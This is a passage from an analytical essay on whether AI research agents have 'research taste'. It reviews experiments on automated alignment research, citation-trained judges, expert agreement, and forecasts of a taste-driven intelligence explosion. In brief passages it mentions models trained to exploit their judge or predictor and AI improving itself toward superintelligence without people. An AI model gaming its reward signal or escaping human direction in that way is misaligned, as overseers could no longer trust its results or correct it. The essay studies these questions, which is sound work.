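People still helped by giving each agent a different research direction at the start. A team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score than a team without them. Nine copies of one model tend to favor the same approaches, and the undirected agents soon converged on a few, such as having the larger model learn from its own answers.

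### Twenty-eight researchers and 30 ideas

The second project compared agents with a larger group of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and deception. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

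A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five benchmark scores, so failing to improve on just one benchmark made it zero. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each with a paper on at least one of the behaviours, had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They had 2.5 years of experience on average and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

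The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could learn from every trial. An agent whose method damaged the model too much could make it gentler and try again. This difference matters a lot because the score drops to zero so easily. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that even the agents' winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, though never by enough to fail the check.

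The agents also had many more attempts. Their result for each behaviour is the best of about 150 methods, while people submitted about four ideas per behaviour. If the agents' ideas were no better on average than the researchers' and quality followed a normal curve, the best of 150 ideas would be 2.65 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only 1.03. Even when the agents took the lead, they had probably tried about 20 methods, and the best of 20 would be 1.87 standard deviations above average. The agents could therefore have won through the number of trials alone. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people then refine them. An agent costs them about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

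They also tested whether human ideas make a good starting point. In 30 new searches, the agents had to begin with one of the researchers' ideas, carry it out faithfully and try to improve it, though they could drop it if something else was clearly better. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Assigned directions had helped in the earlier project, but giving five agents five different human ideas did not help here.

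This result is more interesting than the contest, because both groups had similar numbers of trials. But it does not show that human ideas are useless. All the agents read the same survey of the literature before they started, so they all had plenty of human ideas to draw on. The starting idea may also have mattered less as results came in, as the prior does in πBO. And a researcher who can follow a project and object to a bad decision contributes more than one who hands over a page of notes at the beginning.

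### Unnecessary, or already in the models

The agents may have gained nothing from the researchers' ideas because the starting point makes no difference after enough trials, in which case trial and error would have replaced intuition. Alternatively, the agents may already have known what the researchers could tell them. They would then have an equivalent of the researchers' intuition, so the researchers' ideas would add little.

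Some details in the blog version support the second explanation. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% belonged to one family. A language model rated the human ideas no more novel, giving them 36 and 41 on these two behaviours, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. Agents and researchers seem to have drawn on the same literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one search on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be luck, but it suggests that the agents used what people had written.

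*TasteVal* is stronger evidence, because it keeps the number of trials from deciding the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small network, and between May 2025 and April 2026 the average speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. A better model might achieve this through better ideas or simply by writing and testing code faster. In *TasteVal*, GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 had the same Coder and the same 40 hours of processor time. If running the loop were enough, they should have finished close together, but their multipliers differ by a factor of about 85. (GPT-4 also had a simpler set of tools, because it could not use them reliably over a long run, so part of the difference may come from a lack of stamina.)

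This is a serious problem for the claim that machines can improve networks without understanding anything. An automated researcher seems to need something that serves the same purpose as an expert's intuition, and the best models now have enough of it to compete with experts on problems with clear scores. Noise still misleads these models more easily than it misleads the strongest experts, but they may be better at recognizing promising ideas that experts would dismiss.

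A direct test would give the same 150 trials to a program that combines published techniques at random. If the program found training methods as good as Claude's, the number of trials would explain the agents' success. Another test would give the 28 researchers a Coder and 48 hours, so that they too could learn from their results. In either experiment, people would still have decided which behaviours to study, which benchmarks represent them and how much damage to a model's other abilities is acceptable.

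## Judging which problems are worth working on

Learning to judge whether sycophancy is worth reducing is harder than learning to choose experiments that reduce it, because feedback on that judgment takes years and researchers have no agreed way to score it.

Suppose a researcher completes two projects a year and waits three years to see whether anyone builds on each one. After ten years, the researcher knows how 14 projects turned out, which is fewer results than Karpathy's agent gets in two hours. Kahneman and Klein would not expect reliable intuition to develop from so little practice. The results are also hard to compare. If one project cuts the cost of training by a tenth and another reveals how models learn to deceive people, the researcher has no common unit for judging which was the better choice.

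*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) compares choosing a problem to picking a mountain, and choosing experiments to deciding how to climb it. *TasteVal* chose the problem for everyone. To test or teach problem choice, researchers need a substitute for the true answer. So far they have mostly used citations, experts' preferences, and resemblance to what people later published.

### Learning from citations

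In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by its expected citations over time. They defend this measure by citing the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published through 2024. In each pair, one paper had clearly more citations than the other. Both came from the same field and period, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others.

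They then trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. For each pair, the model writes several answers with its reasoning. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to

(r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If six are right, the right ones get only about +0.6. A right answer therefore counts for more on a pair that the model usually gets wrong.

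The table shows how training changed the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters. As in Wen's test of published ideas, the model had to answer correctly with the papers presented in both orders.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
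| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training also helped on pairs of papers linked to the same computer-science professor, so the judge must have learned more than which names are famous. It may have learned to detect both quality and popularity, since it succeeded with both reviewers' scores and online attention. The 2025 papers had little time to gather citations, so the test on them measures early popularity better than lasting impact. Abstracts also tend to report how well the work turned out, which a researcher cannot know when choosing a problem.

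Tong and colleagues next used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes ideas. This model reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas (28 comparisons for eight ideas), and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's idea to the untrained model's for 81.5% of papers. When an ordinary language model replaced the citation-trained judge during training, the figure was still 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, training with the ordinary model achieved 23 of the 31.5 points gained, and learning from citations added only 8.5.

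Nobody carried out any of the ideas. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose experiments, it learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes until real experiments exposed them. Tong's idea generator could have learned to exploit its judge too. The panel provides some protection, but its members may share the judge's bias toward ideas that sound important.

### Thirty-eight papers without their results

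The authors of *TastyBench* gave language models a task closer to a researcher's. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. For each paper, they fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months,

citations after t months = a + bt

and ranked the papers by b, which they call citation velocity. A language model summarised the core idea of each paper and left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas in pairs.

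All three models ranked the papers poorly, both when asked which project to pursue and when asked which would gather citations faster. Longer summaries hardly helped. Gemini did better when it read the whole introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking.

These results are compatible with Tong's. Nobody had trained the models on citations, the summaries hid the results, and every paper was on the same narrow topic. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models had to rank successful papers against each other, whereas Tong's pairs had clear winners. With only 38 papers, a modest ability to predict citations could also go unnoticed.

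*TastyBench* ends with doubts about its measure, citation velocity, which may partly reflect how much compute the researchers had or how famous they were. The measure also covers only published work, so it cannot show whether a model would recognise a project that is going to fail. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether they can predict citation velocity any better than models can.

Researchers mainly earn citations for work that many others can soon use. A new training method that is easy to add to anyone's code will be cited quickly. A paper that persuades people to abandon a hopeless approach may save more effort, but they may never cite it because they have moved on to other work.

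### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Asking experts avoids the wait. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety in *TASTE*. They think human judgment has to stand in for the true answer in this field because much of the work concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

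Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not talked to each other, so any rise in agreement cannot come from one partner giving in to the other. The table shows how often these researchers preferred the same proposal, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
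| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Although discussion did not raise agreement overall, it seems to have helped researchers work out which of their opinions deserved confidence, perhaps because a partner pointed out something they had misread. Averaging the partners' original scores did not have this effect, giving only 57% agreement. But the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so the true figure could be below 60%.

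For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. This estimate often combines scores from two people who each rated one proposal in the pair. Where one person had rated both, agreement was 83%.

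### What 53% agreement says about shared intuition

If experienced researchers share an intuition about which projects are worthwhile, they should agree more often than they would by chance. Before discussion, these ten agreed only slightly more often than that.

Low agreement does not prove that everyone was guessing, however. Suppose each pair of proposals has a better one, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

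q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to each researcher being right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% to about 87%. Being right 62% of the time is a real but weak ability, and researchers who had it would agree with one another only slightly more often than if they were guessing, so the data fit pure guessing just as well.

The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because one model wrote them all and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones. The researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and some were judging work outside their specialty.

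A language model sorted 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions by their main cause. About a third came from misreading, unclear writing or not knowing earlier work, which more time could largely fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and experiments could settle many of those. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project differently. Experiments cannot settle these disagreements, and the formula above does not apply to them, because neither researcher is wrong.

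The evidence supports a shared intuition about some clear cases, but little beyond them. The ten researchers who took the *ArchitectureIQ* test also beat chance by only a moderate margin, but their answers could be checked against training runs. For judgments about which problems are worth working on, experts' agreement is the only sign that a right answer exists.

### How the models did

The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. If all the models had been guessing, the highest score on 92 pairs would still average almost 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time.

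The models relied too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points when they couldn't see the question, but only on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Another difference seems to reflect values more than a lack of knowledge. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences fairly well but had little bearing on the models' own stated preferences. The models mostly preferred the proposal they judged more important, and those judgments predicted the researchers' choices poorly. A model could therefore score higher by giving more weight to novelty, without understanding research any better.

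A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss their judgments. One of the authors conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The author also argued that a model with a large reasoning budget should not need a staged debate, though nobody has yet tested whether one would help.

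In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two of 40 proposals written by a language model and entered them in a real selection round alongside proposals from professional researchers. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and none of the selectors noticed that a machine had written them.

If experts disagree, a model could learn one person's preferences. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings of ideas and uses it to generate more ideas that this researcher will like. This removes the need for a common standard, but it rewards the researcher's blind spots along with their insight.

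### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

Researchers reveal their preferences by what they spend months working on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use these choices as the standard for judging proposals written by language-model agents. They gave the agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write over 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers people published between January and August 2026.

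A language model broke each proposal and paper into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counts as matched if it agrees with the same part of at least one of the five most similar proposals. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers have a match for a given part among the other human papers, that part has weight −log₂ p. For example, a part has weight 2 if a quarter of papers have a match and weight 4 if a sixteenth do.

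The agents reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. It averages only about 12% for ideas, since people in the same field seldom work on the same ideas either. The human papers also had an advantage in this comparison, because the people writing them could respond to what happened in 2026.

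Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the directions a community pursues than at turning them into concrete approaches. Their agents, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did match problems more often than approaches, but they needed help to cover a wide range of problems. In the field of automated research, people's papers covered 200 kinds of task. Agents that chose freely covered 36, and agents that received assigned topics and could see one another's proposals covered 192. The undirected agents in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors also soon converged on a few approaches.

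Some language models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each word. Loading a needed expert from slow memory wastes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent that had identified the same problem proposed leaving the network unchanged, predicting which experts it would need, and fetching them early. The proposal counts as a miss because it doesn't match the paper's method, though it isn't a foolish idea.

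### Whether a different choice is a worse one

To find out whether proposals without a human counterpart were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 11 points lower overall than the papers, whether or not they had a counterpart. But for chance of success, proposals with a counterpart scored 15 points lower than the papers, and those without one scored 26 points lower. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals are weaker rather than just different.

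The evidence is suggestive at best. Reviewers correctly suspected a machine behind 86% of the proposals, so the test was only partly blind. The human papers had also been filtered in a way the proposals had not, because people seldom publish projects that fail. And the reviewers were predicting success from a description, a task on which Wen's 25 experts did no better than chance.

Resemblance to human work was also a poor guide to which models wrote better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its overall rating came within three points of the human papers. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, but the contrast is large. Perhaps vague proposals match more papers because they rule out less.

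A better reason to worry when models depart from human choices is that they all depart in the same direction. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, asked each model for a new idea, and compared it with the published paper.

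Only 12.1% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Integrating or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas, but in only 5.1% of the human ones. People more often replaced one component or separated two mechanisms that others had confused. Replacement was the main operation in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of the ideas from two models that the researchers examined closely. Those two models' ideas resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

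Chen, Zhao and Cohan measured variety with normalized entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 7

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in each of seven categories of motivation. It is 1 if all seven are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one. People scored 0.93, and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. Reasoning made the models less varied. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that connected separate work rose from 50% to 71%. Reading summaries of the full papers did not help either.

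The task encourages this habit, since a model given a handful of papers and asked to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them. Rewording the request gave similar results, but the models still had the same material to work with. Chen, Zhao and Cohan point out that real researchers also draw on tacit expertise and failed attempts. Anyone can propose combining two methods after reading the abstracts, but learning that a component needs replacing can take a month of struggling with it. The models' ideas may therefore lack variety partly because the models lack this experience.

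Combining known methods is respectable research, and most of the experts' submissions in *TasteVal* did it. A single project of this kind is no worse if a machine proposes it. But if a thousand automated researchers all look for things to combine, they will duplicate one another's work and miss the same opportunities. Finding out what the machines' unusual ideas are worth would require carrying out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals with equal budgets, which none of these studies did.

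### Does such a model learn only fashion?

Critics can object that a model trained on citations, preferences or published papers learns what is fashionable. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi develops this objection for systems that predict or recommend research in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. A topic may attract papers because it is promising, or because funders like it, famous people work on it and journals publish it. A system that accurately predicts which topics will attract papers has to learn all of these influences. It is a fallacy to conclude that a project is worthwhile because people are likely to pursue it, since research does not always develop as it should.

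A model's recommendations can also make its predictions come true. If a trusted model predicts that a topic will be important, hundreds of laboratories might take it up and cite one another, which would make the prediction look accurate. Khosrowi notes that accuracy on past papers avoids this problem, but once people follow the model's advice, accuracy no longer distinguishes good judgment from influence. Measuring the difference would require knowing what researchers would have done without the model. Good projects that only people would have thought of might never be started, without anyone noticing.

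People also learn taste from a community. Students absorb it from supervisors, reviewers and widely admired papers, and Collins thinks that some knowledge can be acquired only in this way. Human communities also follow fashions. LeCun recalled that machine-learning researchers neglected neural networks for over ten years. People can still develop good judgment in such communities, so learning from a community does not rule it out.

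This reply defeats the strongest version of the objection, but people have two protections that a model trained only on approval lacks. The first is that they run experiments, whose results sometimes contradict what their colleagues think. (Models that learn from experimental results have this protection too.) The second is that they disagree with each other. The 53% agreement among safety researchers is a problem for anyone who wants a common standard, but it means that ten researchers will pursue different projects, and a few will persist with something the rest consider hopeless, as some people did with neural networks. If every laboratory used the same model to choose its problems, they would all make the same mistakes.

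Researchers could test how far a citation judge has learned what is fashionable by training one on papers and citations from before 2005. They could then see whether it rates highly the work that became important after 2012 or only the work that was popular in 2006. They would need a language model trained on nothing written after the cutoff, since any current model's training data includes later text that shows which work became important. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss papers whose influence comes late.

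Even a judge that passed this test would not settle which problems matter. Khosrowi argues that the answer depends partly on social, moral and political values. In Khosrowi's view, people cannot state their values at the start and leave the rest to a machine, because they often discover what they care about during the research. Concern about biased algorithms, for example, grew out of work on algorithms that turned out to be biased.

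Values cause less trouble when the aim is already fixed. A company that wants a more capable model will eventually find out whether a line of research helped, and can use the result to correct a judge that has learned to favor fashionable work. Much safety research has no such check. The author who replied to critics of *TASTE* expects laboratories to train models' judgment on easily checked research by default, and is unsure how well that judgment will carry over to research that is harder to check. Automated researchers may therefore learn to choose good problems in capabilities research before they can do so in safety research.

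## Whether more computing can replace good judgment

If automated researchers are slow to develop good judgment, a laboratory could try to compensate by running more experiments. Suppose one experiment in 50 succeeds when an expert chooses it, and one in 1,000 when a program without intuition does. The program needs 20 times as many runs for each success, but buying more processors may be easier than developing judgment. However, a poor researcher's success rate could also be zero, and then more runs would not help. *what if we make research compute-bound?* (2026) points out that a bad research loop can use unlimited compute and produce no knowledge, for instance because it optimises the wrong score or runs experiments that cannot tell one hypothesis from another.

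### Random and Bayesian search

Random search is the simplest substitute for judgment. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio compared it with expert tuning of 32 hyperparameters in deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network. The experts had combined manual choices with a grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. Random search did as well as the experts on four of seven datasets and better on one.

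Random search did so well because only a few hyperparameters matter much on any one dataset. A grid with five values for each of three hyperparameters takes 125 runs, but if only one hyperparameter matters, those runs test just five different values of it, while 125 random runs test 125. The important hyperparameters differed from one dataset to the next, and researchers using random search didn't have to know which they were. They still had to choose ranges that contained good values.

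The runs in a random search don't depend on each other, so a laboratory can do them all at once. Bayesian optimization usually needs far fewer runs, but Franceschi and colleagues point out that it is inherently sequential, since it uses earlier results to choose the next setting. It also assumes that the results follow a pattern its statistical model can capture. DeepMind used Bayesian optimization to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

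A good search can make up for most of the disadvantage of a simpler design. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which programs judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Logistic regression was right 91.56% of the time after an automatic search over seven settings, though people had chosen which settings to search. Two neural networks, the leading method at the time, scored 91.58% and 92.22%.

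In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, no language-model agent beat the best classical method on Karpathy's training task, though the agents used older models than the ones that overtook experts in *TasteVal*. For tuning a fixed list of settings, mechanical search was at least as good as the judgment of those older models.

### Stopping weak runs early

A laboratory can run more trials if it doesn't finish most of them. In a method called racing, which dates from 1994, the laboratory starts many candidates and drops each one when the evidence against it is strong enough.

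Suppose a laboratory has 81 candidates and a full run takes 81 hours. Training them all fully would take 6,561 hours. If the laboratory instead trains each candidate for one hour, then follows HyperBand's rule of keeping the best third and tripling the training time, each of the five rounds takes 81 hours. The total is 405 hours, about a sixteenth as much.

Someone still has to know how long a run must last before its score is meaningful. For example, a network with a high learning rate often looks worse than others until the rate comes down near the end of training, so a program that stops it after an hour will not record the improvement. In Li and Talwalkar's test, the design that ranked first early on finished last.

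### Small models as a guide to large ones

Laboratories also save compute by experimenting on small models and extrapolating. They fit a scaling law such as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is the compute used in training, L is the loss, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are numbers fitted to the small runs.

To choose between two designs, a laboratory can fit a curve to each and compare them at full size. The design that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale. Suppose two designs have the same minimum loss, and their losses above it are C^(−0.05) and 1.1·C^(−0.06), with C measured in multiples of the smallest run. The first design is 10% better at the start, but the second overtakes it at about 14,000 times the compute. If the second exponent is really 0.058, the second design doesn't overtake the first until about 150,000 times. A small error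 in the fit could therefore lead the laboratory to choose the wrong design.

Mistakes in the small runs also distort the scaling laws fitted to them. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from their fits that most extra compute should go into larger models rather than more data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference between the two findings partly to the learning-rate schedule, which the OpenAI researchers had not matched to the length of each run. More small runs with the same schedule would have repeated the error.

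Mathematical theory can sometimes replace both trials and intuition. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to carry settings from narrow networks to wide ones. With the Adam optimizer, and with matching changes to the initial weights, their rule for most of a network's layers is

η_large = η_small × (small width / large width)

"Tensor Programs V" gives a rule for lowering the learning rate in proportion as a network gets wider. If 0.004 is the best rate at a width of 256, the best rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.00025. In one test, researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the results to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computing as training the larger model. The rule does not cover settings that keep a network from memorising its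 training data, such as dropout, and it cannot help with choosing the data or inventing a component.

### Runs too large to repeat

Even when 5% of designs are good, random search needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. If a laboratory's largest run occupies all its processors for three months, 59 runs of that size would take almost 15 years. The laboratory therefore has to settle nearly everything with smaller runs before it commits to a design for the largest one.

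Extra compute makes results from small runs more precise but not more representative of large ones. Averaging 100 runs cuts the random error to a tenth, but if a trick helps only small models, the average will just measure that benefit more precisely. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents found for learning from a weak teacher did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Large training runs would also slow an intelligence explosion, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many of its discoveries. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this retraining, very fast explosions became less likely in their forecasting model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

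### Many runs at once or one after another

Suppose a project involves ten decisions with five options each, and nobody can tell which option is right until all the earlier decisions are right. With five processors, a laboratory can test all the options for one decision at once and finish in ten rounds. To finish in five rounds, it has to test every combination of options for two decisions at once, which takes 25 processors. To finish in one round, it needs 5¹⁰ processors, or nearly ten million.

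Decisions in real projects rarely depend on one another this strictly. If the ten decisions don't affect one another, 50 processors can settle them all in one round. So extra processors can replace a sequence of experiments only to the extent that each experiment makes sense without the results of the others. A researcher who guesses the first two decisions correctly saves two rounds, which extra processors could save only at great expense.

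Adding researchers has a related limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a "stepping on toes effect", meaning that each additional researcher working in parallel contributes less. For instance, if output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, 100 times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much.

*TasteVal* gave each researcher only one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel computing is probably growing faster than the one they measured, but they have no data on it.

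### What weak models do with the same hours

Every model in *TasteVal* had the same processor time, but some of the weakest ones proposed far more experiments.

| Researcher | Experiments proposed per run | Rejected before running | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 403 | 233 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 16 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Best human experts | 49 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | Under 1 | 2.3 |

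A single experiment can include several training runs, so these figures are not exact counts of trials, but they show that generating many ideas is not enough.

The multipliers can make compute and judgment look more interchangeable than they are. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, meaning the experts reached its final score in about 3 of their 40 hours. Even with 14 times as long, o1 might never have matched the experts' final score, because it seldom moved on from its first solution. The multiplier measures how much compute good judgment saves, but a weak researcher may be unable to make up the difference with any amount of compute.

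The comparison is steadier among strong models. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 when Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every run at various points from 10 hours onwards.

Computing can also improve judgment directly, if a laboratory uses it for thinking instead of experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The intervals overlap, but the trend is larger than the modest gains from reasoning in most tests of prediction. Perhaps reasoning helps more in the middle of a project because there is more to think about, such as what earlier results mean and which run to cancel.

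### Whether most progress is incremental

Anthropic gives a different reason to expect machines to speed up research even without exceptional taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this kind of work well. On this view, large-scale progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get results.

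Anthropic argues that research would accelerate even if Claude never developed good taste, because people could concentrate on choosing directions, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and machines do the rest instantly, each person can direct at most 20 times as much work. The limit is 100 times at 1% and about 11 times at 9%. Reaching these limits would also require enough processors for all the extra experiments.

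Anthropic acknowledges the objection that choosing research directions matters most, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the ability to choose them well. A decision that takes 5% of the time can determine whether the other 95% is worth anything. If people have to choose 20 times as many directions, and do so less carefully, much of the gain could disappear.

Incremental work also requires judgment. When a large run breaks, someone has to decide which of several possible causes to investigate, and whether an apparent fix worked or the score rose by chance. Claude's success at this kind of work is therefore poor evidence that judgment is unnecessary. Anthropic's argument is convincing for routine improvements, but largely because its models have become better at routine judgment.

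A forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, supports the more modest claim that progress could be fast without superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates compute growth and algorithmic improvement under deliberately conservative assumptions. In most simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. That result depends on compute growing at its current rate, whereas an explosion driven by taste could happen with the processors a laboratory already has.

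### How research taste enters the AI Futures Model

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published a model of such an explosion in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, its research taste catches up with the best human researcher's. In the third, it improves itself without people until it reaches superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

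Taste affects progress through a loop:

1. An AI system's ability depends on its effective compute E, which is the compute used to train it multiplied by software efficiency S. Efficiency measures how much the algorithms get out of each unit of compute.
2. The system's taste, in standard deviations above the median human researcher, rises with the logarithm of E. The value of its choices rises exponentially with that number, so every tenfold increase in E multiplies taste by the same factor.
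3. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is the average of everyone left, so it rises slowly at first and then faster.
4. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes experiments.
5. Software efficiency grows according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort. The larger β is, the faster new improvements become harder to find, so β is a complexity brake in the form of a number.
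6. Higher efficiency raises E, and the loop returns to step 2.

Automated coding increases throughput, but it helps less when experiments have to wait for processors. Better research taste can still help then, because it gets more progress out of each experiment.

The model's makers call an explosion driven by taste alone a "taste-only singularity". A simplified version of the loop, with throughput and training compute held constant, shows when this happens. If AI does all the research and its taste grows in proportion to S^k, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(k − β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − k) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and k is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and progress slows. If k is 0.6 instead, each takes about 7% less time, and progress accelerates until it approaches the limits of taste or software. In Forethought's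 own model, progress similarly accelerates only if a number called r is greater than 1.

So the forecast depends heavily on two quantities that are hard to measure. The model's makers say that only some of its parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project forecasters estimated the best researcher's taste at 4 to 4.35 times the median researcher's.

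### From 51% to 88%

Jaffe and Sherburn used *TasteVal* to estimate how quickly taste improves, which had previously been a guess. They compared compute multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of a model's general ability. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. The parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. Replacing his rate with the 4.6-point rate would raise k in the simplified loop from 0.4 to about 0.7, so successive doublings would get faster instead of slower.

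The table shows how the full model's results changed over 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the rate from *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion driven by taste alone | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

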